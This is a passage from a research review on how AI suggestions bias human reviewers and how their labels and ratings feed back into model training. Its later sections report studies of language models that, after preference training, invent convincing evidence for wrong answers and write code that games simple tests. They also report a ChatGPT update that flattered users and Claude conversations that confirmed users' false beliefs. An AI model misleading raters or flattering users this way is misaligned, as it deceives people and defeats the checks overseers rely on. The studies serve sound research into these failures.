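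Other studies report gains but could not have detected this kind of harm. For example, *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024) showed clinicians only correct advice. If an explanation simply makes people agree more, the extra agreement will look like an improvement in a study like this.

### Explanations that fit what a reviewer already believes

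When a model flags a post and highlights the word "destroy", confirmation bias may lead a moderator who thinks the forum is hostile to take the highlight as proof of a threat, and one who thinks it is friendly to conclude that the model only matches keywords. If the moderators simply deferred to the model, both would accept the flag.

To tell the two apart, researchers need to know what people believed beforehand. They can then compare how far people move towards explanations that agree with those beliefs and explanations that don't. If people are simply deferring, they should move equally far towards both.

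*Expl(AI)ned* (Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz, 2023) compared the effects of AI predictions with and without explanations on 153 German property experts. The experts first estimated how much a flat's city, its balcony and the local share of Green voters each raised or lowered its price per square metre. They then priced eight flats. One group had no help, another saw an AI model's price, and a third also saw how many euros each attribute had contributed to that price. Afterwards, all the experts estimated the attributes' effects again, without help.

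Those estimates changed by an average of €166 in the group without help, €165 among experts who had seen only the model's prices, and €299 among those who had seen explanations. Unexplained answers shifted people's own judgement in the faces experiment, but the property experts shifted only when they saw reasons. If a reviewer's standards drift in the same way, a company that adds explanations may speed up the drift.

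The explanations influenced experts about 50% more when they agreed with an expert's earlier belief, for instance that a balcony raises the price. Agreement made no difference for beliefs that experts held with little confidence, so the asymmetry must have come from the confident ones. This is good evidence that the experts weren't simply deferring to the model. It is less clear that they were being irrational, because someone who knows a market well has reason to distrust a model that contradicts her. Rational or not, the effect is a problem in a feedback loop, because reviewers and model reinforce the mistakes they share, while the reviewers' own mistakes, which the model might have corrected, tend to survive.

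In a companion experiment, 607 lay people decided whether to lend money to strangers based on ten traits of each. The AI's explanations marked competitiveness as a strong sign that a borrower would not repay. Participants already treated it as a bad sign, and they did so more strongly after seeing the explanations, even once the AI was gone. They had originally given the most weight to agreeableness, which the explanations showed to be almost irrelevant. They gave it less weight while the explanations were on screen, but afterwards they weighted it as they had before.

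Explanations also made these participants less accurate. Those who saw only predictions made the more profitable choice 63.1% of the time, compared with 57.5% for those who also saw explanations. The gap was about as large after the help ended (62.7% against 56.5%). Much of the difference came from highly competitive borrowers who the model predicted would repay. People who saw explanations overruled those predictions 46.5% of the time, more than twice as often as people who didn't. The model had weighed competitiveness against nine other traits, but participants seem to have given that one trait too much weight. An explanation can therefore lead people to reject a correct suggestion, which is the reverse of what happened with the beer reviews.

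People form beliefs about a system as well as about the task. In *Anchoring Bias Affects Mental Model Formation and User Reliance in Explainable AI*, Nourani, Roy and colleagues (2021) varied the order in which people saw a system that explained its outputs succeed and fail. Those who saw it succeed early came to understand it better but also relied on it too much. Simple deference can't easily explain this, because the order wouldn't matter to people who were merely deferring. The effect of first impressions is closer to anchoring than to confirmation bias, though a moderator who has decided that a system is good may then excuse its later mistakes. Companies that train new reviewers on easy cases could be giving them the same favorable first impression.

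### Two wrongs in pathology

A model's mistake may also match one the reviewer has already made. Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024), in *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, looked for this "false confirmation" in the experiment where pathology experts estimated tumour cells, first alone and later with a model's help. They focused on cases where the expert's original estimate, the model's estimate and the final estimate were all wrong in the same direction, and the final estimate was off by more than five points.

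For every ten points between an expert's own estimate and the model's, the expert's final answer ended about six points from the model's. Experts may prefer advice close to their own view, but the same pattern would appear if they always moved a fixed share of the way towards the model's estimate. An expert who always moves 39% of the way will finish about 6 points from the model's estimate if the two start 10 points apart, and about 18 points from it if they start 30 apart.

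To rule this out, the researchers estimated how much weight experts gave each number. An expert with a fixed habit would use the same weights whether the advice was near her estimate or far from it.

| Model's estimate | Weight on the model | Weight on the expert's own estimate | Average confidence (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 15 points of the expert's | 0.60 | 0.25 | 3.87 |
| More than 15 points away | 0.43 | 0.47 | 3.24 |

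Rosbach and colleagues conclude that the experts showed confirmation bias. The evidence is suggestive, but the weights are less reliable than they look. When two estimates are close together, it is hard to tell statistically which one an expert followed. The researchers also selected the two sets of cases differently, since only the nearby advice had to be wrong in the same direction as the expert. A simpler measure of reliance differed much less, at 0.55 for nearby advice and 0.49 for distant advice.

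With a ten-second limit, the link between distance and reliance weakened. The researchers had expected the opposite. They suggest that hurried experts deferred more, whether or not the model agreed with them. All the experts saw explanations with the model's estimates, including coloured dots on the cells it had counted and a typical example of each kind of cell. The experiment therefore can't show whether explanations reduced or worsened false confirmation.

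### When checking is cheap

Some researchers think explanations have helped less than hoped because most are hard to check. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit. They tested this with mazes in which a simulated AI suggested an exit. One kind of explanation highlighted the AI's route, which went through a wall when the AI was wrong. Another described the route in words, which participants had to match to the maze step by step. Explanations reduced over-reliance when the maze was hard to solve but the route was easy to check.

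An invented example shows why. Suppose the AI is wrong about one maze in five, and a participant would give up 100 seconds to avoid a wrong answer. Accepting every suggestion is then as bad for her, on average, as losing 20 seconds per maze. She can solve an easy maze in 10 seconds and a hard one in 60. Tracing a highlighted route takes 5 seconds, and following written directions takes 15 seconds in an easy maze and 40 in a hard one. If the route is wrong, she has to solve the maze as well.

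| What she does | Average cost, easy maze | Average cost, hard maze |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts the suggestion unchecked | 20 seconds | 20 seconds |
| Solves the maze herself | 10 seconds | 60 seconds |
| Checks the highlighted route | 7 seconds | 17 seconds |
| Checks the written directions | 17 seconds | 52 seconds |

Without an explanation, a reviewer would solve the easy mazes herself and accept whatever the AI suggests for the hard ones. A highlighted route saves her a little time on the easy mazes, where she would have caught the mistakes anyway. On the hard ones, it makes checking worthwhile, so she starts to catch mistakes she would have let through. Written directions don't change what she does, because solving the maze herself or accepting the AI's suggestion always takes less effort than using them to check.

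Even the highlighted route stops helping if the AI becomes accurate enough. If the AI is wrong about only one maze in twenty, the reviewer loses 5 seconds on average by accepting a suggestion unchecked, while checking a hard maze takes her 8. She would do better to accept everything, including all the remaining mistakes. A company that wanted her to keep checking would have to make mistakes matter more to her or make checking even faster.

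Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation is useful only to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer. Suppose a fact-checking model marks "The bridge opened in 1932" as false. If it shows a sentence from the city's records giving the date as 1937, a reviewer can compare the dates in seconds. If it instead writes that 1932 is unlikely because the city was short of money, the reviewer still has to look up the date herself.

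Fok and Weld think that in most tasks, no explanation makes the model's answer easy to verify. Mazes are unusual because a valid route proves that the exit is right. Highlighting a word in a post can't prove that the writer meant it as an insult, and a heat map can't prove that the rest of a scan is healthy. Explanations therefore probably help least with omission errors, because the reviewer has to look at what the model did not flag.

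Comments from Bansal's participants fit this account. Among those who described how they had used the explanations, 29 said they used them to read faster and 17 to check the AI's reasoning. People who read faster can miss evidence against the AI's suggestion. One book review began with praise and ended with criticism, which a participant who stopped at the highlighted opening would have missed.

Explanations sometimes expose a mistake. *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension*, a 2025 study of lay people reading radiology reports, included cases that both the participants and the AI had got wrong. In these cases, the effect was the opposite of false confirmation: seeing the AI's explanation for its wrong prediction moved participants' judgement towards the right answer, possibly because the explanation gave them something they could judge for themselves.

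### Written arguments and charts of bias

Language models can easily write a rationale for almost any answer. In Anthropic's trial, most of the analysts later repeated the agent's arguments. But every analyst saw both the arguments and the agent's preference, so the trial can't show how much the arguments added to the effect of the preference. Measuring that would require a group that saw only the preference.

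A smaller experiment has the same gap. In *What's the Difference?* (Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues, 2026), 81 people chose among three diagnoses for an invented patient, then heard a spoken recommendation that linked one diagnosis to the symptoms in two or three sentences. The researchers had written one for each diagnosis in advance. Participants changed their answer in 45.7% of trials where the recommendation contradicted it and 1.2% of trials where the recommendation agreed.

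The researchers treat this difference as confirmation bias, but people who are told they are right have no reason to change their answer. Confidence is a little more informative, since it rose when the recommendation agreed with people's diagnosis and barely changed when it didn't. However, some of the people it contradicted had switched to the recommended diagnosis and may have felt confident in that instead. The researchers did not score any answer as correct, so the switching may or may not have been sensible. It does suggest that people can change their minds in either direction after a couple of plausible sentences, regardless of which diagnosis is right.

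Explanations can also describe the model's known faults instead of justifying its answer. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) tried this with 48 non-experts who decided whether to grant parole. Participants made 8 decisions alone, 16 with an AI recommendation, and 32 with a recommendation and a chart of the AI's supposed bias against an ethnic group. They agreed with the AI 58.9% of the time without the chart and 56.6% with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.305). Accuracy stayed at about 60% throughout.

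The researchers report that the charts made decisions fairer. They measured unfairness partly as the gap between a participant's accuracy on male and female candidates, which averaged 24 points for people working alone, 17 with the AI and 11 with the charts. But such gaps shrink as people make more decisions, because random errors average out. An unbiased person who was right 60% of the time would show average gaps of about 27, 19 and 14 points over 8, 16 and 32 decisions. The researchers concluded from a simulation they ran beforehand that the unequal numbers of decisions would not matter, but the gaps they found are no larger than chance would produce, so the improvement in fairness may not be real.

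The agreement result is also a weak test of whether such charts reduce automation bias. The AI's recommendations were right exactly half the time, and someone who ignored them completely would still have agreed with about half. At 58.9% agreement, participants were not following the AI much to begin with. The charts came from random numbers, so they could not have helped anyone work out which recommendations to reject, though they could have made participants more suspicious of the AI in general.

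## Studies of labelling and training on reviewed outputs

Developers use reviewers' answers to train the next model and often to test it. Most studies of this half of the loop measure how a model's suggestions change the labels, without retraining a model on them. The studies that do train a model on people's judgements mostly concern chatbots, which developers train partly on ratings of whole answers.

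### How far suggestions move the labels

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* collected more than 7,000 annotations of remarks from community discussions by 410 annotators. The main set was 200 remarks by New Yorkers about the pandemic and vaccination. Annotators chose from about 20 labels, such as "not wanting to get the virus". Five people labelled each remark, and a label counted if at least three of them chose it. One group worked without help, while others saw labels suggested by a language model (GPT-4 or Llama 3.1), either in a line of text or already highlighted on the screen.

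Only 40% of the labels that GPT-4 proposed had majority support among unassisted annotators. When annotators could see the proposals, the figure rose to between 81% and 87%, and telling them that the suggestions came from AI did not prevent the increase. All five annotators endorsed 8% of the proposed labels without help and 38% when the labels were already highlighted.

The suggestions saved no time. Annotators without suggestions spent an average of 54 seconds on each remark, compared with 66 to 79 seconds for those with GPT-4's suggestions and 91 seconds for those with Llama's. Some of the extra time went on a question about how helpful the suggestions were, which the unassisted group didn't have to answer. Annotators with suggestions felt more confident and thought they understood the community better, but they did no better on questions that tested their understanding of the task.

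The labels changed enough to alter what a researcher would conclude from them. Unassisted annotators found four remarks in which someone had based a decision about vaccination on data, which made data the rarest of the personal motives. Annotators who saw GPT-4's suggestions found 19, which made it tied for second most common.

It is harder to tell whether the labels got worse. An annotator choosing from 20 labels can easily overlook one that fits, and a suggestion may remind her of it. The task had no answer key, and people working alone often disagreed, so their labels are a weak standard for judging the reviewed labels. The experiment shows that reviewed labels move much closer to the model's, which is harmful if the model is wrong but useful if its suggestions include correct labels that the annotators missed. The researchers did not train a model on the reviewed labels.

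### Why a model scores well on labels it influenced

Labels that people made with a model's help are a poor test of that model, even if people reviewed every one. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* measured this with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines precision (the share of the model's labels that are right) with recall (the share of the right labels that the model found). The same GPT-4 answers averaged 0.47 against the labels of unassisted annotators and 0.79 against the labels of people who had seen GPT-4's suggestions.

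The score rose most for remarks about health education by community organisations, from 0.20 to 0.76. It stayed at 0.81 for remarks about life after the pandemic. The inflation therefore seems greatest where the model and unassisted people disagree most, which is also where a developer most needs an accurate test.

Suppose, for example, that a moderation model flags 40 of 100 posts as abusive. Moderators who can't see the flags agree that 20 of those are abusive and find 10 abusive posts that the model missed. Moderators who can see the flags accept the model's decision on half of the 30 posts where the first group disagreed with it.

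| | Moderators who can't see the flags | Moderators who can see the flags |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged posts they call abusive | 20 of 40 | 30 of 40 |
| Unflagged posts they call abusive | 10 | 5 |
| Model's precision | 50% | 75% |
| Model's recall | 67% | 86% |
| Model's F1 score | 0.57 | 0.80 |

A better model could have produced the same rise, so the developer can't tell from the score whether the model has improved. In the illustrative model of monthly retraining, the same effect made a model with 40% accuracy appear to have 94%. The obvious protection is a test set that people label without seeing the model's output.

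Using a second model as the judge may not help much. Llama scored 0.62 with GPT-4's labels as the correct answers, but only 0.44 against the labels of unassisted people. Language models seem to share tendencies in this kind of task, so labels that one model influenced would probably inflate another model's score as well.

A related problem can arise even if the people who made the test labels never saw a suggestion. Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026), in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, asked 51 secondary-school students to look for arthritis in 50 knee X-rays, once with an AI model's help and once without. The researchers had trained the model on labels from a public collection of X-rays. Measured against that collection's labels, the students were 60.4% accurate without the model's help and 65.3% accurate with it.

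One radiologist and two trainees then graded the same X-rays independently and judged 23 of them too borderline to classify. On the other 27, the students' accuracy rose from 78.4% to 80.8%, but the increase was not statistically significant in the main analysis (p = 0.178). A more sensitive comparison of the students' answers just before and after they saw the model's answers showed a small gain on those 27.

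Most of the apparent benefit had come from the 23 borderline images. After seeing the model's answer, students switched to the collection's label on those images 116 times and away from it 26 times. The model had learned how the collection's graders handled borderline knees and passed this on to the students, which counted as accuracy because they were scored against the same collection's labels. When Baltay and colleagues treated every borderline knee as healthy, or every one as arthritic, the benefit was again too small to distinguish from chance. But the three graders often disagreed about the exact grade, so their labels are only a second opinion. The study suggests that testing people against labels from the same source as a model's training data can overstate what they gain from the model.

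### Which mistakes get through

Wrong labels do the most damage in retraining when they recur within one kind of case. *Bias in the Loop* gives some idea of which mistakes might recur in this way. In its experiment, 2,784 people checked greenhouse gas emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. The researchers had written these suggestions themselves and deliberately put mistakes in some of them.

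Participants caught 82% of figures with mistyped or invented digits, and about 77% of those taken from the wrong year or category. But they caught only 31% of figures that came from the right place but broke a rule in the instructions, such as the requirement that a figure cover the whole company. In one table, the suggested figure was right but looked wrong to anyone unfamiliar with two ways of counting emissions from electricity, and only 21% of participants accepted it. Each of these rates is based on very few examples, since everyone saw the same ten tables.

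If the pattern holds more widely, review is best at removing the least harmful errors. Mistyped digits are scattered, but a model that has learned a rule incorrectly makes the same mistake wherever the rule applies. If 69% of reviewers accept that mistake, a majority vote will usually accept it too.

The effort of correcting a figure also affected the labels. Half of the participants only had to mark wrong figures, while the other half also had to type in the right ones. Those who had to type rejected fewer suggestions. They let more mistakes through, which the paper emphasises, but they also overturned fewer correct figures. Their accuracy was slightly higher in a simple comparison (68% against 66%), but there was no difference once the researchers adjusted for other factors.

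Making corrections more laborious matters for a feedback loop because a larger share of the remaining errors then agree with the model. A reviewer's error agrees with the model when she wrongly accepts a suggestion, but not when she wrongly rejects one. A company that tracked only accuracy wouldn't notice this shift. Many labelling tools have this bias built in, because accepting a box or a draft takes one click and fixing it takes several.

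Two other changes made no clear difference. One was a bonus of 75p for the most accurate tenth of participants, which may have been too small or too hard to win. The other was whether the first three suggestions were all correct or all wrong. This second result is at odds with the experiment by Nourani and colleagues, in which people who saw a system succeed early relied on it too much. Perhaps three tables were too few to leave an impression, or perhaps people form a stronger view of a system that explains itself.

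Participants spent almost the same time on wrong suggestions as on right ones (54 and 55 seconds), so they may often not have suspected an error. The experiment had no group working without suggestions, so it can't show how many of the mistakes people would have made anyway. It measured only labels, and no model was trained on them.

### Models that learn while people label

In interactive training, the model updates after every few labels instead of once a month, and the person who supplied them sees the new suggestions almost at once. Such systems often use active learning, in which the model also selects the cases to be labelled. It usually selects those where its prediction is least certain, because their labels improve it most. If a moderation model gives one post a 51% chance of being abusive and another a 98% chance, it selects the first. This saves labelling effort, but reviewers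 may never see a mistake that the model makes with 98% confidence.

Some systems also show the model's reasons and let people correct them. If a model flags "I am going to destroy you tonight" because of the word "destroy", a moderator could reduce that word's weight in conversations about games. One such correction might replace many separate labels.

Ghai, Liao and colleagues (2021), in *Explainable Active Learning (XAL)*, compared active learning that explains the model's predictions with ordinary active learning and with a version that showed predictions without explanations. Explanations helped people judge how far to trust the model and encouraged more detailed feedback, but they also anchored people to the model's predictions and made the work more demanding. Anchoring is a particular worry here because a model that has only begun to learn makes poor predictions, and annotators' corrections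 are the main thing that could improve them.

*Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* (Beck, Lee and colleagues, 2021) reports a small experiment with a model that suggested labels to people and could learn from the labels they chose. Twenty-one students decided whether tweets supported, opposed or merely mentioned government measures against the pandemic, or were unrelated to them. Seven students worked without suggestions. Another seven saw suggestions from a fixed model trained on 200 tweets labelled by experts. The other seven began with the same model, but in the second of two rounds each had a personal copy that learned from that student's own labels after every ten tweets.

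On average, students accepted suggestions at about the same rate in both rounds, even when the model was learning from them. Students with the fixed model accepted 73% of its suggestions in the first round and 72% in the second, and those with updating models accepted 68% and then 69%. The fixed model correctly labelled about 68% of the expert-labelled tweets that the researchers had held back from its training, so these are roughly the rates one would expect from careful students.

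The students whose models updated grew more different from one another, though the averages didn't show it. One accepted fewer suggestions as her model adapted to her. Another, whose model had changed less than most from the original, accepted more than anyone else in the group. A loop could plausibly stall this way, because a model that learns from someone who accepts nearly everything is mostly learning from its own output. Beck and colleagues conclude that suggestions from an updating model don't amplify bias in general, but that the effect varies from person to person.

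They also removed one student in the updating group who had accepted almost every suggestion, taking less than a second per tweet on average. This was sensible for a dataset that other researchers would use, but that student's model was the most likely to go wrong. The results therefore probably make the loop look safer than it would be in a company that didn't screen its reviewers.

The suggestions appeared to make students much more accurate. On 60 tweets that experts had also labelled, students matched the experts 71% of the time without suggestions, 91% with the fixed model and 83% with updating models. However, these 60 tweets came from the 200 that the researchers had used to build the model, and its suggestions for them were right at least 94% of the time. The result shows what people gain from suggestions that are nearly always right, and most of the suggestions in the experiment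 were less accurate than that.

The researchers found better evidence of a benefit when they trained new models on each group's labels, leaving out the 60 shared tweets, and tested them on the experts' labels. The models trained on labels from students who had seen suggestions did better than those trained on labels from unassisted students. Knowledge had apparently passed from the experts to the first model, then to the students, and then to the next model. Errors could spread the same way, but this loop started from good labels and preserved them. It was too short to show whether that would last, since there were about 70 new tweets per student for retraining.

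### Preference training

Developers of chatbots often can't label answers as simply right or wrong, because a question about how to console a friend has many good answers. They use preference training instead, which trains a model towards the answers that human raters prefer. The usual method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, has four steps:

1. Developers take a model that has learned to predict text and train it on examples of good answers.
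2. The model writes two answers to the same question, and a person picks the better one. Raters do this for many thousands of questions.
3. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict the raters' choices. It gives each answer a score.
4. The first model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely.

In the standard version of the third step, if answer A scores s points more than answer B, the reward model predicts that a rater would choose A with probability 1/(1 + e^(−s)). A one-point lead means a 73% chance, and a two-point lead means 88%. The scores come entirely from people's choices, so a wrong answer that usually wins comparisons gets a high score.

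This can reward a model for being convincing, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose raters approve 80% of right answers, 40% of wrong answers with clumsy arguments, and 70% of wrong answers with polished ones. If a model is right half the time and argues clumsily when it is wrong, raters approve 60% of its answers. If it learns to polish its wrong answers, approval rises to 75%. To reach 75% through accuracy alone, it would have to be right 87.5% of the time. Training rewards both improvements equally, so the model tends to learn whichever is easier.

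Preference training differs from retraining on corrected labels, where a classifier learns whatever mistakes reviewers happened to let through. Because preference training samples many answers and reinforces those that score well, it can find mistakes that raters are especially likely to miss. Accurate raters leave fewer such mistakes to find, but if they all miss the same kind of mistake, answers that contain it can still score well.

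### Models trained to convince

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this happens in practice. They trained small language models, now several generations old, on two tasks. In one, the model read a story, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a short program. Human reviewers then judged whether the outputs were correct, without knowing whether they came from the model before or after preference training. The reviewers had three minutes for each question and ten for each program. They could read the story, and they could run and test the program.

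For the questions, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of answers to similar questions and the other on people's general preferences between chatbots. They had too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded the programming model for passing the two easiest tests of each program. This imitated the evaluators in a pilot study, who had mostly relied on a few simple tests.

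| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs approved before training | Wrong outputs approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of similar answers | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general chatbot preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' real accuracy barely changed. People approved more outputs because they had become worse at spotting the wrong ones. They still made an effort, using the full three minutes on the questions and spending slightly longer than before on the programs. After training, the question-answering model invented more believable evidence for its wrong answers and contradicted itself less. The programming model wrote code that was hard to read but passed the simple tests people tried. When Wen and colleagues rewarded models for real correctness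 instead, the models improved at the tasks and misled people far less often.

Later work has weakened this evidence considerably. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the question-answering model received only the first few hundred words of each story during training. They estimated that 86% to 88% of the shortened stories didn't contain enough information to answer the question. The reward model received none of the story. When they reran the original training, the model gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

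In the invented example, a model that can't read the story can't get more answers right, so it can gain approval only by making its arguments more convincing. Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with a newer model and the full stories, using the reward model based on general preferences. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original study it stayed at around 50%. When they shortened the stories again, accuracy was barely better than guessing, though the newer model's accuracy didn't fall as its reward rose. Missing text therefore explains why the original model failed to improve, but it may not explain everything about how that model behaved.

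The original study's first author told Chandna and colleagues that the missing story text was deliberate, because human judges in an earlier experiment hadn't seen the whole story either. Chandna and colleagues reply that those judges had other help, and that the paper doesn't mention the restriction. They also found that the programming task cut off about a third of the problem descriptions and limited program length, which could itself have encouraged dense, unreadable code.

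Chandna and colleagues retested only one of the three settings and didn't repeat the part with human evaluators. The finding that people approved more of the trained models' wrong answers still stands, but the criticism undermines the claim that ordinary preference training would produce such models. The results suggest that training can teach a model to convince people instead of being right, most likely when the model can't find the right answer or the raters can't check it. As AI models take on harder work, raters will more often be unable to check their answers.

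Both groups trained models on human judgements or imitations of them, and the original study, by Wen and colleagues, also measured the effect on people. Neither group trained another model on the evaluators' mistaken approvals, so neither study followed the loop into a second round.

### The flattering update to ChatGPT

Chandna and colleagues accept that training on feedback has encouraged misleading behaviour in real products, though they distinguish between ratings by ordinary users and ratings by paid annotators. The best-documented case is an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI released the update on 24 and 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw it on 28 April. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

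OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, including whether answers are correct, safe and helpful. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. Other changes were meant to improve how the model used fresh data and its memory of earlier conversations. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. It also thought the users' ratings had probably amplified the shift towards flattery, because people sometimes favour agreeable answers.

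OpenAI's checks before release failed. Its standard tests gave good results, but none of them measured flattery. The company also gave the update to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of other users. Those who had the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI went with the favourable numbers and released the update.

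One measure in that trial was thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, the same kind of data that had just become a reward signal. A model trained to earn approval is likely to do well on a test that measures approval, just as GPT-4 did well against labels it had influenced. The expert testers were arguably more independent because they judged the model against a written description of how it should behave.

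This is OpenAI's own account of its mistake, and the company published no experiment that removed the new signal while keeping the other changes. People outside the company therefore can't tell how much of the flattery came from users' ratings. In an earlier post, which a user copied to OpenAI's forum as *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI more simply blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. Both accounts fit the theory of preference training. The case is evidence that the problem can reach a real product, but it doesn't measure how large the problem is. People interrupted this loop within days, once the flattery was plain enough to notice. OpenAI said it would add tests for flattery and let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when its metrics look good.

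### Ratings from people who share the error

Flattery is fairly easy for an outsider to recognise, but it is harder to see when a user has come to believe something false and is grateful to the model for confirming it. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for such conversations among Claude users in *Who's in Charge?*, a study by researchers at Anthropic, the University of Toronto and a third research group. They said a conversation had "disempowerment potential" if it could distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's moral judgement with the model's, or leave the model to make personal decisions that should reflect the user's own values. In some of these conversations, Claude confirmed users' theories that they were victims of organised surveillance. In others, it wrote messages to partners and relatives that users appeared to send word for word.

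A language model sorted 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025 by severity. The most common kind of severe case, severe potential to distort beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. Moderate or severe cases of any kind made up about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and less than 1% of those about software.

The researchers also examined a separate collection of conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. For all three kinds of disempowerment, conversations with moderate or severe potential had a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the baseline. Training a model on these ratings without any correction would reward some of the behaviour developers most want to avoid.

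The finding is limited evidence of harm. Few users rate their conversations, and those who do may differ from the rest. The classifier judged whether a conversation could have misled someone or displaced their judgement, not whether it did. Some people may also have good reasons to hand over a decision, and Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings could reflect a lasting wish to defer.

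In some conversations, the harm did seem to have happened. People who had sent messages drafted by Claude sometimes came back to say that they regretted it and that the words hadn't been their own. A rating they gave before sending the message couldn't have reflected that regret. Most people who had adopted false beliefs and acted on them still held those beliefs and expressed no regret. This is the second route by which an error can return to a model, where the reviewer comes to share it. Asking these users to take more time over their ratings would not help, because they sincerely think the model was right.

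A company can filter out such ratings or outweigh them with other signals. Sharma and colleagues point out that developers no longer rely on human feedback alone and often add training data generated from a written description of how the model should behave. This makes the loop through human raters weaker than when the method was new, though ratings still play a central part.

Better instructions for the reward model may not be enough either. Sharma and colleagues tested a reward model that Anthropic had explicitly trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. On invented prompts, it sometimes preferred the answer with more disempowerment potential. The researchers didn't train a new chatbot on its scores or on the users' ratings, so the study shows what the feedback would reward, but not how much it would change a chatbot's behaviour.

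## Evidence from systems in use

In an experiment, researchers can hide a model's suggestions from some reviewers to find out what reviewers would have decided without them. Records from working systems rarely allow this comparison. If a doctor agrees with a model, the record shows her final answer but not whether she would have reached it alone, and often not whether it was right.

### How missing outcomes can hide mistakes

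An organisation often learns the truth only about cases that someone examined, and the model helps choose those cases. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. A child-welfare agency, for example, finds out what is happening in a home only if it investigates. If it wrongly turns down a call about a child in danger, its records may look the same as if the child had been safe.

Suppose a hotline receives 1,000 calls a month, each about a different child, and 100 of the children need help. The agency investigates only the calls that a model recommends. The first version of the model recommends 120 calls, and investigators find a child who needs help in 80 of them. The agency never learns about the other 20 children and files their calls as "no concern". The next version, trained on these records, rates calls like those as safe and recommends fewer of them. After several updates, the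 model recommends only 40 calls.

| | First version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Calls investigated | 120 | 40 |
| Investigated calls where the child needed help | 80 | 36 |
| Children in need whom the agency missed | 20 | 64 |
| Recorded accuracy (investigated calls only) | 67% | 90% |
| True accuracy (all 1,000 calls) | 94.0% | 93.2% |

The accuracy the agency measured would rise from 67% to 90%, while the number of children the model missed would more than triple. True accuracy would hardly show the problem, because 900 of the children don't need help and both versions of the model correctly dismiss nearly all the calls about them. The policing simulation went wrong in a similar way, because officers found crimes only where they patrolled.

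### Screeners who overrode faulty scores

Occasionally a system shows wrong suggestions by accident, and researchers can later work out what it should have shown. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied one such accident in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, at the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. From August 2016, the hotline's screeners saw a risk score from 1 to 20 for most calls when deciding whether to investigate. If the predicted risk of the authorities removing a child from home was high enough, the system labelled the call a "mandatory" investigation, and screeners needed a supervisor's approval to turn it down.

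Because of a fault, the model received zeros in place of some facts about the families, so some of its scores were too high or too low. The researchers recalculated the scores and compared them with the scores screeners had seen and the decisions they had made. Their data covered 11,802 calls from before and after the launch.

The scores influenced the screeners. Before the launch, they investigated 58% of the calls that the model would have labelled mandatory, and afterwards they investigated 71%. But they still used their own judgement, investigating 66% of all calls labelled mandatory and 57% of those labelled mandatory by mistake. They were especially good at spotting scores that were too low. Among calls with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the rest.

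They seemed less able to spot scores that were too high, except at the top of the scale. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study of sentencing in Maryland that found the opposite pattern. Judges tended to discount miscalculated sentence recommendations that were too harsh but follow those that were too lenient for a violent offence.

The hotline study is some of the best evidence that experienced people can catch a model's mistakes in real work, but the screeners had several advantages. They could look up the correct facts in the county's database, and they had learned the job before the scores existed. The mistakes also came from a broken data feed, not from the screeners' own past decisions. The screeners would probably have had more trouble seeing mistakes caused by a bias the model had learned from them. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired after the launch would do as well.

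Some calls with a mistaken label may have deserved an investigation anyway, so the 57% is not a rate of commission errors. The researchers counted a score as wrong if it differed from the one the model should have shown, but that score could itself be wrong about the child.

After the launch, investigators opened a new case for 21% of the calls they looked into, up from 18%. As with the recorded accuracy in the invented example, nobody knows how many children needed help among the calls that screeners turned down. But this figure is more trustworthy because screeners sent about 45% of calls for investigation both before and after the launch. If investigators found more children in need among the same share of calls, screeners probably missed fewer, unless the mix of calls had changed or investigators had become more willing to open a case.

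### Detection with the AI switched off

Another way to observe reviewers' own judgement is to turn the AI off once they are used to it. Some hospitals have done this with colonoscopy, in which a doctor guides a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. The AI marks possible growths on the screen as the camera moves.

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) analysed records from four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool in late 2021 and used it on some days but not others. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. They found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the tool was introduced, and in 22.4% of the patients they examined without it in the three months after.

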